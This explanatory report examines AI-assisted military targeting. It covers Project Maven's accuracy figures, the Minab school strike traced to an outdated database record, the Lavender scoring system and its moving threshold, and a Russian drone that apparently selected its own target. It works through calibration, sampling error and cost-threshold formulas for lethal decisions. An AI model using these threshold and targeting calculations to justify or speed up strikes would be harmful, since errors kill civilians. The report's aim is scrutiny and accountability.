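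Some limits of the domain are easy to monitor without analysing the image. The aircraft's position and altitude give the viewing angle, so a system trained at 17 degrees can withhold labels from vehicles seen at 30. This check would avoid the overlap that Inkawhich found between known vehicles at a new angle and unknown vehicles at the familiar one. Navigation data cannot reveal a new type of vehicle, so the system still needs its detector for that.

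This approach suits war to the extent that someone can write a realistic list of unknown vehicles and keep it current. A carmaker can survey the roads on which its cars will drive, but an opponent in war may bring in new equipment or modify old vehicles, and nobody will supply images of them for testing in advance. Hodge and colleagues recommend returning to the specification when monitoring reveals something new, and updating the domain, the training data and the safety case. The system has to stop or operate with reduced functions until this work is done. If tests show that the training data cover part of the domain poorly, engineers can also make the domain smaller, but then the system is useful in fewer places.

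They also warn against treating detection as a measure of safety, since a system may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one can still lead to harm. Even a component that is right 99% of the time may fail often enough to cause serious accidents, so they recommend additional monitors and an analysis of how each error affects the whole system.

Monitoring can also track the rejection rate across many images. The detector in the threshold example rejects 12.5% of objects when a tenth of them are unknown. If it begins to reject 30%, about a third of the objects may now be unknown, or the known vehicles may look different because of snow, a damaged sensor or a new flight path. Someone has to examine the rejected images to find out which. Until then, the rise is a good reason to distrust the labels that the system still accepts.

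## Project Maven: accuracy in bad weather and outdated reference data

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Project Maven, a US military program that uses AI image recognition to find targets, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather and other adverse conditions.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, helped the US military select targets in Iran in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The published evidence points to an old database entry that listed the school as a military building. The sky was clear, so weather does not explain the error.

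### Image recognition and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage of the Middle East for militant hideouts, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Google did the early work but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, an American data analysis company, took over.

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 report, the image-recognition models label military equipment such as aircraft and tanks and highlight large changes in where it is positioned. A build-up of vehicles, for example, may indicate a new base.

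The Maven Smart System, the larger program around these models, puts their output on a map together with radar data, phone locations, social media posts and other intelligence. The map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The system can suggest which unit should attack a target and with which munition. In late 2024 it gained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and Klare reports that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. People review the proposals and authorise the attacks, so the Smart System is a decision-support system.

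Project Maven's appeal is its speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for it.

Much of what appears on the map does not come from image recognition. A satellite image can show a building with a wall around it, but the information that the building belongs to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) comes from a stored record.

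### The figures from 2024

Bloomberg's figures cover only Maven's image recognition. They compare it with analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps and, according to Nordot, are based on various types of imaging data. Air Force Times attributes the figures to the Pentagon and cites bad weather and poor visibility as examples of conditions in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The training images came largely from deserts, and the models did worse in other terrain.

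None of these accounts gives the number of test images or specifies whether 60% is the share of objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. The first would mean that Maven missed 40 of every 100 objects, letting targets escape. The second would mean that 40 of every 100 labels were wrong, which endangers people in civilian trucks labeled as tanks. The accounts also omit the analysts' accuracy in bad weather. If it fell too, part of Maven's drop came from images that nobody could read well. Maven's confidence scores are also missing, and an accuracy of 30% in snow is much less dangerous if the scores fall to 0.30 as well.

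The figures are out of date, because developers have had more than two years to retrain the models. Air Force Times still cited them in March 2026, in an article about the Minab strike.

The project has had trouble with changed conditions since its start. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who first led it, described an early deployment in an article reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The new location had more scrub and fewer buildings, as well as animals that had not appeared in some of the training videos. He said the software still worked, but the team had to refine it during the first five days.

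### What one average hides

Suppose testers run a classifier on 1,000 images and it labels 600 correctly. Sorting the same results by terrain and weather might give this table. The numbers are invented.

| Terrain and weather | Images | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 600 | 432 | 72% |
| Woodland, clear | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| Desert, bad weather | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Woodland, bad weather | 100 | 24 | 24% |
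| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The average depends mostly on the clear desert images because there are so many. If the classifier misclassified every bad-weather woodland image, the average would fall only from 60% to 57.6%.

If a unit in a northern forest in winter had bad weather on three days out of four, its accuracy would be 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 54%, or about 32%. This is lower than the 60% the same classifier scored earlier only because the mix of conditions is different.

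Accuracy can also differ by type of object. The 100 woodland images in bad weather might show 20 parked aircraft, of which the classifier labels 16 correctly, and 80 vehicles, of which it labels 8 correctly. The 24% accuracy would then combine 80% for aircraft with 10% for vehicles. A commander who knew this could use the labels for airfields and ignore them for forest roads.

Measuring accuracy for each combination of conditions takes many test images. If a system gets 8 of 80 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 5% to 19%. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and ten kinds of object make 200 combinations, so testing each with 100 images would take 20,000 labelled images, many showing rare equipment in rare weather. Testers can start with the combinations that a unit is likely to meet and mark the others as untested instead of assigning them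 the average accuracy.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Associated Press reconstructed the attack in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as an IRGC base and had once been part of the base. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town. On the morning of 28 February, after news of bombs falling on Tehran, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many pupils were still at the school when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

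Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

Counts of the dead vary. A resident told the Associated Press that doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies that evening, probably an undercount. Iranian state media reported about 150 dead the next day and later 168. American reports in the following months ranged from at least 165 in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) to about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

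The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London research group that records civilian casualties. It spent months checking open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. The group's page *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike that killed* gives Airwars' total as between 157 and 168.

### The outdated record and the missed note

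Satellite images show the building's change of use in stages. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Zee News reported that images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

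An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated that database, and in 2026 it still listed the building as an IRGC facility.

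The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the play markings were already there, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Someone apparently saw, or could have seen, a school in the image and kept the label "military".

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

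The Pentagon's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and mosques might have stopped the strike, but Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Cuts to the centre under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ended its work on updating the list.

### Bloomberg's report and Palantir's denial

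In March, according to Klare, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed "human error in wartime". Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's account.

According to those officials, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab site, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout. Some personnel at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. CENTCOM's civilian harm team, which had shrunk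 from ten people to one, did not review the site.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. This does not contradict Bloomberg's main finding, because a program can work as designed while its users expect it to do something it was never built to do. None of the published accounts establishes whether Palantir or the military encouraged that expectation.

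The accounts also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

Satellite images and the school's own website confirm the school's physical history independently of any government. The account of the missed note comes from anonymous officials, although the Associated Press heard much the same from its own source. The claim that officers relied too heavily on Maven also comes from anonymous officials, who were describing an unpublished report. Zee News says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack.

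### The Pentagon inquiry

The preliminary findings in March were that the United States was responsible, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, he submitted a first version of his report in April and CENTCOM has held it since.

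On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. A United Nations fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that it was, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

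By October the investigation had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to withhold the report until after the congressional elections, although a Pentagon official called the investigation "ongoing". Defence bills in both chambers would force the report's release. On 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to an article in The Atlantic relayed by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* reports that an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that month also cited the school strike.

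### Why a check on the image would miss a wrong entry

If planners take a target's coordinates and description from a database, no classifier labels an image of the target, so there is no confidence score to calibrate. Ukrainian drone makers interviewed by Air Force Times thought the missiles at Minab had simply flown to the coordinates they were given.

Now suppose a classifier does check an image of the site and reports "building, 0.97". The label is right and the score may be perfectly calibrated. The error is in the next step, where the system attaches the words "IRGC facility" from the database to the building. The chance that the target is valid depends on both steps:

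P(valid target) = P(image label is right) × P(record is right, given that the image label is right)

If 2% of the records are out of date, about 20 of 1,000 targets will be wrong even with a flawless classifier. Better calibration improves the classifier's confidence estimates but does not correct the records.

Out-of-distribution detection fails for a similar reason. If a model was trained largely on desert images, a low building in a walled compound in a dry landscape probably resembles its training data, so even a perfect detector would accept it.

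The football pitch and play markings in the image were evidence against the record. To find that evidence, a program or a person has to check whether the image and the record agree, which is a different task from labelling objects or spotting unusual images. In November 2026, the company Vals tested whether AI models can recognise the school in satellite images. An automatic comparison with a public map could also have revealed the discrepancy, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want one.

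The age of an entry is also useful evidence. If a share r of buildings of some type changes use each year, the chance that a correct entry is still correct after t years is

P(still right) = (1 − r)^t

If an entry has a 3% chance of becoming wrong each year, one that was right when an analyst made it has an 81% chance of still being right after seven years. At 1% a year, the chance is 93%. These rates are invented, and real ones would differ between, say, airfields and office buildings. But showing the date of the last check beside each entry in a target list would at least help reviewers decide which ones to look at first.

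### Showing a confidence score to the people who decide

The "high confidence" in Bloomberg's account referred to people's belief in a record, not a classifier's score. Still, the episode raises the question of whether people decide better when software displays a confidence score, or whether a high score only makes them defer to it.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the program's overall reliability. The others, who also saw its confidence updated as they flew, had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

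*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, found less benefit from showing people a model's confidence. Participants predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Seeing the model's confidence led them to follow its advice more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that for accuracy to improve, the person must also have knowledge the model lacks.

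Maven's figures from 2024 can illustrate why both results are plausible. Suppose the program labels 100 objects, 40 with a confidence of 0.95 and 60 with a confidence of 0.37, and gets 38 of the first group and 22 of the second right. An analyst who is right 84% of the time in both groups should follow the program on the first 40 objects and ignore it on the rest. Together they would get 38 + about 50, or about 88, right, compared with 60 for the program alone and 84 for the analyst alone.

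But the analyst may find the same objects hard. If the analyst is right on 96% of the first group and 76% of the second, the average is still 84%. Following the program on the first group now gives 38 + 46, or 84 right, so using the score does not improve on the analyst's own accuracy.

Both calculations assume calibrated scores. If snow cuts the program's accuracy to 30% while it still reports 0.95, an analyst who follows the scores will be right about 30% of the time and would do much better without them. Displaying confidence therefore makes sense only in conditions where someone has tested the scores. Also displaying the program's measured accuracy in snow would give the analyst a reason to doubt the 0.95.

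### How much human review can catch

The argument for human review rests on good evidence. Analysts were much more accurate than Maven in the 2024 comparison, and a person noticed the school in 2019. In Iraq in 2003, the officers of one Patriot battery held fire because they took time to examine the flight data.

The several stages of review before the Minab strike seem to have relied on the same premise. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a wrong entry. If they check independently, the entry gets past all five 1 time in 32. If they all start from the same record, they may succeed or fail together, in which case it gets through half the time. For the same reason, the agreement of several Patriot sites on a false missile track was weak evidence that the missile was real.

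An independent check would need a reviewer who uses other sources, or who looks at a recent image before reading the label. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step of this kind, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. Shanahan, now retired, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

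The main objection concerns time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures also made grave mistakes, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. But when 20 people do the work of 2,000, fewer people are likely to remember an old note or question a label. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become a formality.

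Since the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Smart System. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official database, so people have to follow up on each flag.

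Software may be better suited to checking a target list than to choosing targets, because a false alarm only leads an analyst to recheck a correct entry. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the program flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. It would produce about 59 flags, of which 9 are real errors, and one wrong entry would stay on the list unflagged. A precision of 15% would be terrible for a weapon, but analysts with three days can examine 59 sites far more carefully than 1,000.

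## Lavender: a 90% accuracy figure and a movable threshold

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system. According to Israeli intelligence officers, it rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the officers' accounts in April 2024. The Israeli military rejects the officers' description and calls Lavender a database.

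As the officers described it, Lavender was a decision-support system that used personal data such as phone records. It didn't classify images, and even Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group critical of it, says it is not an autonomous weapon. This report covers it because the officers gave an accuracy figure and explained how the military arrived at it and how the threshold moved. The published accounts of Maven and the Air Force test contain much less of this information.

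### What the officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed officers who served in the war after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that developers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics these people shared, then rated other residents by how closely they matched. Anyone who rated above the threshold became a potential target.

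A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists characteristics that could raise a person's rating in such a system, including changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may do both simply because the war has displaced them.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Ynetnews relays a Guardian report on the same check, but that report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

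At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. Lowering the threshold increased the number. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. When the military defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the list also filled with police officers and civil defence workers.

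B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. This check cannot catch the error he called most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women, removing the women raises precision only from 90% to about 92%.

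The officers disagreed about how long this went on. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Another said the military added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets on this scale.

### The Israeli military's account

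In a response published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said Lavender cross-references existing intelligence and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported members is in effect a list of potential targets.

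In a longer explanation (2024, last updated in October 2026), the IDF says that nobody may treat a person as a target only because the database includes him. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst has to examine the intelligence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also says it regularly verifies the data and that the tool reduces errors. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, give a similar account in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), calling such tools a very preliminary part of the targeting process.

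Some of this disagreement arises because one side describes the rules and the other describes practice. A directive may require an independent examination, but officers under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets are likely reasons for such a short review.

The two accounts also contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people at all. NZ Herald, drawing on more than a dozen interviews, describes a percentage score for how likely someone was to belong to a militant group. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff set the threshold and stressed that people made the final decisions. This evidence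 makes it fairly credible that a score existed, but the 90% figure is less certain because it comes only from unnamed officers. Neither IDF text mentions an accuracy figure or a sample check, and the military had not answered detailed questions from May 2024 when Human Rights Watch published *Gaza*.

### What reporting since then has added

In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, opened at the Venice Film Festival. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. According to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*, one of them says that Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers and made mistakes. That figure is consistent with the 37,000 people, because one person may use several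 numbers.

Abraham says that several sources support every key claim in the film. However, the film is only partly new evidence, because it builds on reporting published between 2023 and 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that the IDF rejected the film, objecting that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served. The IDF also says that only human personnel select and approve strikes.

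Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak says that the system used positive-unlabelled learning, a method that trains on a few confirmed cases and a large population of unknown status. He also says that the military lowered the threshold when aircraft and munitions were available but the list had run out. The two researchers relied on press reports, so they interpret the officers' accounts but don't independently confirm them.

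TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish article in openly partisan language, relays two further claims from +972 Magazine. According to the magazine, the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes, and it recorded as a terrorist everyone whom the algorithm had marked and a strike had killed. If the second claim is true, the army could not use its own records to find Lavender's errors, because they would list people killed after being wrongly marked as terrorists.

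### What a figure of 90% can mean

The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90% figure measures its precision, not how many militants it missed. The figure also can't be used to compare Lavender with the analysts whose work it took over, because the officers gave no comparable figure for them. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend. He may have been right, but confirming that would require testing both.

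The size of the sample limits how exact the figure can be. If the staff checked 300 people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3 percentage points either way. With 200 people it would be about 4 points, and with 900 about 2.

If the 90% accuracy held for all 37,000 people on the list, 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Allowing for sampling error in a sample of 300, the number would be between about 2,400 and 5,000. These figures don't measure deaths, because the military may not have attacked everyone on the list, and attacks on homes also killed people who were never on it.

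A larger uncertainty is what counted as a correct identification. +972 Magazine writes in one passage that the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data included such employees under a loose definition of "Hamas operative".

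Suppose the staff accepted the labels of 270 out of 300 people, and 30 of those 270 were police officers or civil defence workers with no military role. Under the narrower definition, only 240 labels were right, so precision was 80%. At that precision, a list of 37,000 would include 7,400 wrong names. A larger sample would only measure agreement with the loose definition more precisely.

The analysts checking the labels can also be wrong. If Lavender attributed a phone to a militant who had given it to his brother, an analyst who looked at the same phone records might make the same mistake. Suppose 45 of the 300 labels were wrong and the analysts noticed 30 of them. They would report 90% accuracy, but the true figure would be 85%. An analyst may also fail to find evidence against a real militant, which would make the reported figure too low. Only a check against separate sources, such as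 documents or witnesses, could show which kind of error was more common.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Whether 90% is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a target is valid, B the value of a correct attack compared with not attacking, and C the harm of a wrong one. The expected value of attacking is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Attacking is better than holding back only if this is positive, which means pB must be greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

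p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong attack does as much harm (C) as a correct one does good (B), the threshold is 0.50. If C is 9 times B, it is 0.90, and if C is 99 times B, it is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.99, 100 attacks on people who just reach it would include 99 correct ones and one wrong one, and the harm from the wrong one would equal the good from the other 99.

A sample of 300 could hardly support a claim of 99% accuracy. Even if the staff had found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At 90% accuracy, they would have found about 30 errors.

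The formula leaves out bystanders killed in the attack. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the rules allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF says it assesses every strike individually. If an attack causes bystanders a harm D whether or not the target is valid, the condition becomes p > (C + D) / (B + C). If C is 9 times B and D is half of B, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Once D is as large as B, the threshold reaches 1, and even a well-calibrated confidence score can't justify the attack.

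The same quantities can be used to decide when a further check is worthwhile. A check that always finds the truth prevents an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. With p at 0.90 and C at 9 times B, that is 0.9B, so the check is worthwhile unless its drawbacks are nearly as large as the benefit of a correct attack. One officer nevertheless said that he wouldn't spend time verifying a junior militant. Checking 37,000 people for an hour each would take 100 analysts, working eight hours a day, about 46 days. That is a serious delay in a war, but it could also have been a reason to make a shorter list.

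### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The p in the formula is a probability, but a system only supplies a score. Suppose C is 99 times B and officers attack at scores of 0.99, but only 80% of the people with that score are valid targets. In 100 attacks, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, which gives 80B − 20 × 99B, a loss of 1,900B. Officers who followed the rule exactly would do great harm because they mistook a score of 0.99 for a 99% probability.

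There is good reason to doubt that a Lavender rating of 90 meant a 90% probability that the person was a militant. If Rehak is right about the method, the program measured how much a person resembled the known militants. To turn resemblance into a probability, developers also need an estimate of the base rate of militants in the population.

The known militants may also have been a poor guide to the unknown ones. B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, so the training examples probably included relatively many senior ones. But most of the people Lavender marked were junior, and a low-ranking fighter's phone habits may look more like a neighbour's or a policeman's than a commander's. The Air Force program had a similar problem when the viewing angle changed.

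Developers could correct the ratings with histogram binning, but they would need reliable labels, which would again raise the dispute over who counted as a Hamas operative.

### Whether such harms fit on one scale

Many people would refuse to put numbers into this formula. It isn't clear what unit could measure both the military advantage one side gains by killing a militant and the harm of mistakenly killing someone who had no part in the fighting. A ratio of 99 to 1 may look more exact than any moral judgement can be.

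The formula also works in reverse, so it can be useful even to someone who rejects the numbers. An army that attacks people with a 90% probability of being valid targets acts as if a wrong attack were at most 9 times as bad as a correct one is good. Officers who would never state such a ratio can still be asked whether they accept it. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the military treated mistakes statistically, which suggests that somebody had made the trade-off without writing it down.

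The argument does not require an exact ratio. If people agree only that a wrong attack is at least 20 times as bad, the threshold must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95, which rules out 0.90.

The objection does succeed against using the rule as a complete justification. Someone may hold that no advantage to others can outweigh the claim of a person harmed by mistake. No finite C expresses that view, and an infinite C would forbid every attack involving any doubt. A minimum standard of evidence for each person, fixed regardless of the advantage, comes closer. The law of war also has its own rule for cases of doubt, which is not a cost ratio. The formula is therefore best used to identify thresholds that are too low, and a score that passes it may still fail on other grounds.

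### What happens when the threshold falls

If a system's scores rank people at all well, lowering the threshold adds people who are less likely to be valid targets than those already above it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Rating | People | Valid targets | Precision in this range | Precision of the whole list down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 95% |
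| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% | 90% |
| 70–79 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 60–69 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 68% |

With a threshold of 80, the list holds 20,000 people and is 90% accurate. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 10,000 names and triples the number of wrong ones, from 2,000 to 6,000. An officer who still relied on the 90% figure would expect 1,000 errors among the new names, but there would be 4,000. At a threshold of 60, most of the newly added people are not valid targets.

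The average also hides a problem at the original threshold. If C is 9 times B, each person needs at least a 0.90 probability of being a valid target. People rated 80 or above meet that standard on average, but those rated 80 to 89 do not, since only 85% of them are valid targets. The higher-rated people raise the average, so the 0.90 minimum has to be applied to the lowest-rated people on the list.

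By that rule, a threshold should move when B or C changes, or when new evidence changes the probabilities. A shortage of bombs is a reason to raise it, because a bomb used on one target is no longer available for a better one. When the shortage ends, the threshold can return to C/(B + C). Idle aircraft are no reason to go below that, because they do not make a wrong attack less harmful. Yet B. and Rehak both describe a threshold that fell because the military had run out of names.

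The 37,000 names date from the system's peak, when the threshold was probably comparatively low. If the staff drew their sample at a higher threshold, the estimate of 3,700 errors is too low, even if they checked the sample without mistakes.

A military that lowers a threshold therefore needs a new sample, drawn only from the people it has just added. In the table, a random sample of 300 from the full list of 30,000 would include only about 100 of them, and the people with higher ratings would again raise the average. Checking 300 people rated 70 to 79 would give an estimated precision of about 60% for that group, give or take 6 points, a margin small enough to show that the old 90% does not apply to them.

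## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026: fixed object classes and no operator

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that people had sent the drone to the station, but that its onboard software chose which object to hit there, probably a propane tank. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could review that choice, even as briefly as officers said they reviewed Lavender's choices.

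Nothing published so far shows that the software misidentified anything. The drone hit a building before it reached its target, and people were close by. Even when a classifier labels a propane tank correctly and its confidence score is well calibrated, the attack can kill people, because neither the label nor the score covers who else is there.

### What happened at the petrol station

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing model that explodes on impact. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, it dropped steeply towards the station, struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that this was an apartment building and that people were sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, tried to run and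 later died in hospital. The Insider reports that the blast also killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The head of the regional administration announced two deaths that day and nine injuries, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RBC-Ukraine. He said the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and did not mention autonomy. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, which suggests that people had chosen petrol stations as targets.

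Some retellings omit that human choice. The OECD's AI-generated database entry *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drone as "independently" selecting and striking a petrol station. In the fuller accounts, people selected the station, and the drone never reached the object its software had selected.

### What the evidence supports

The New York Times relied on Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and a forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons for thinking that the drone selected its own target. The findings support different parts of that conclusion, and sources outside Ukraine have confirmed few of them.

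| Finding | What it supports | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas on the drones | No operator during the flight | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | No operator during the flight | Ukrainian air defence |
| Nvidia minicomputers | The drones could process images on board | Reporters who photographed two other drones, and Nvidia |
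| Stored images of terrain | Navigation by landmarks | Ukrainian investigators |
| Code naming kinds of objects | Selection of targets on board | Ukrainian investigators |

The drone could have followed a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita notes, so the missing antenna does not prove that software selected the target. The minicomputer could have been used only for navigation. The case for onboard selection therefore depends mostly on the code, which the investigators could read because the module was not encrypted. They say the code showed which kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. No published account reports that anyone outside the Ukrainian investigation has checked this.

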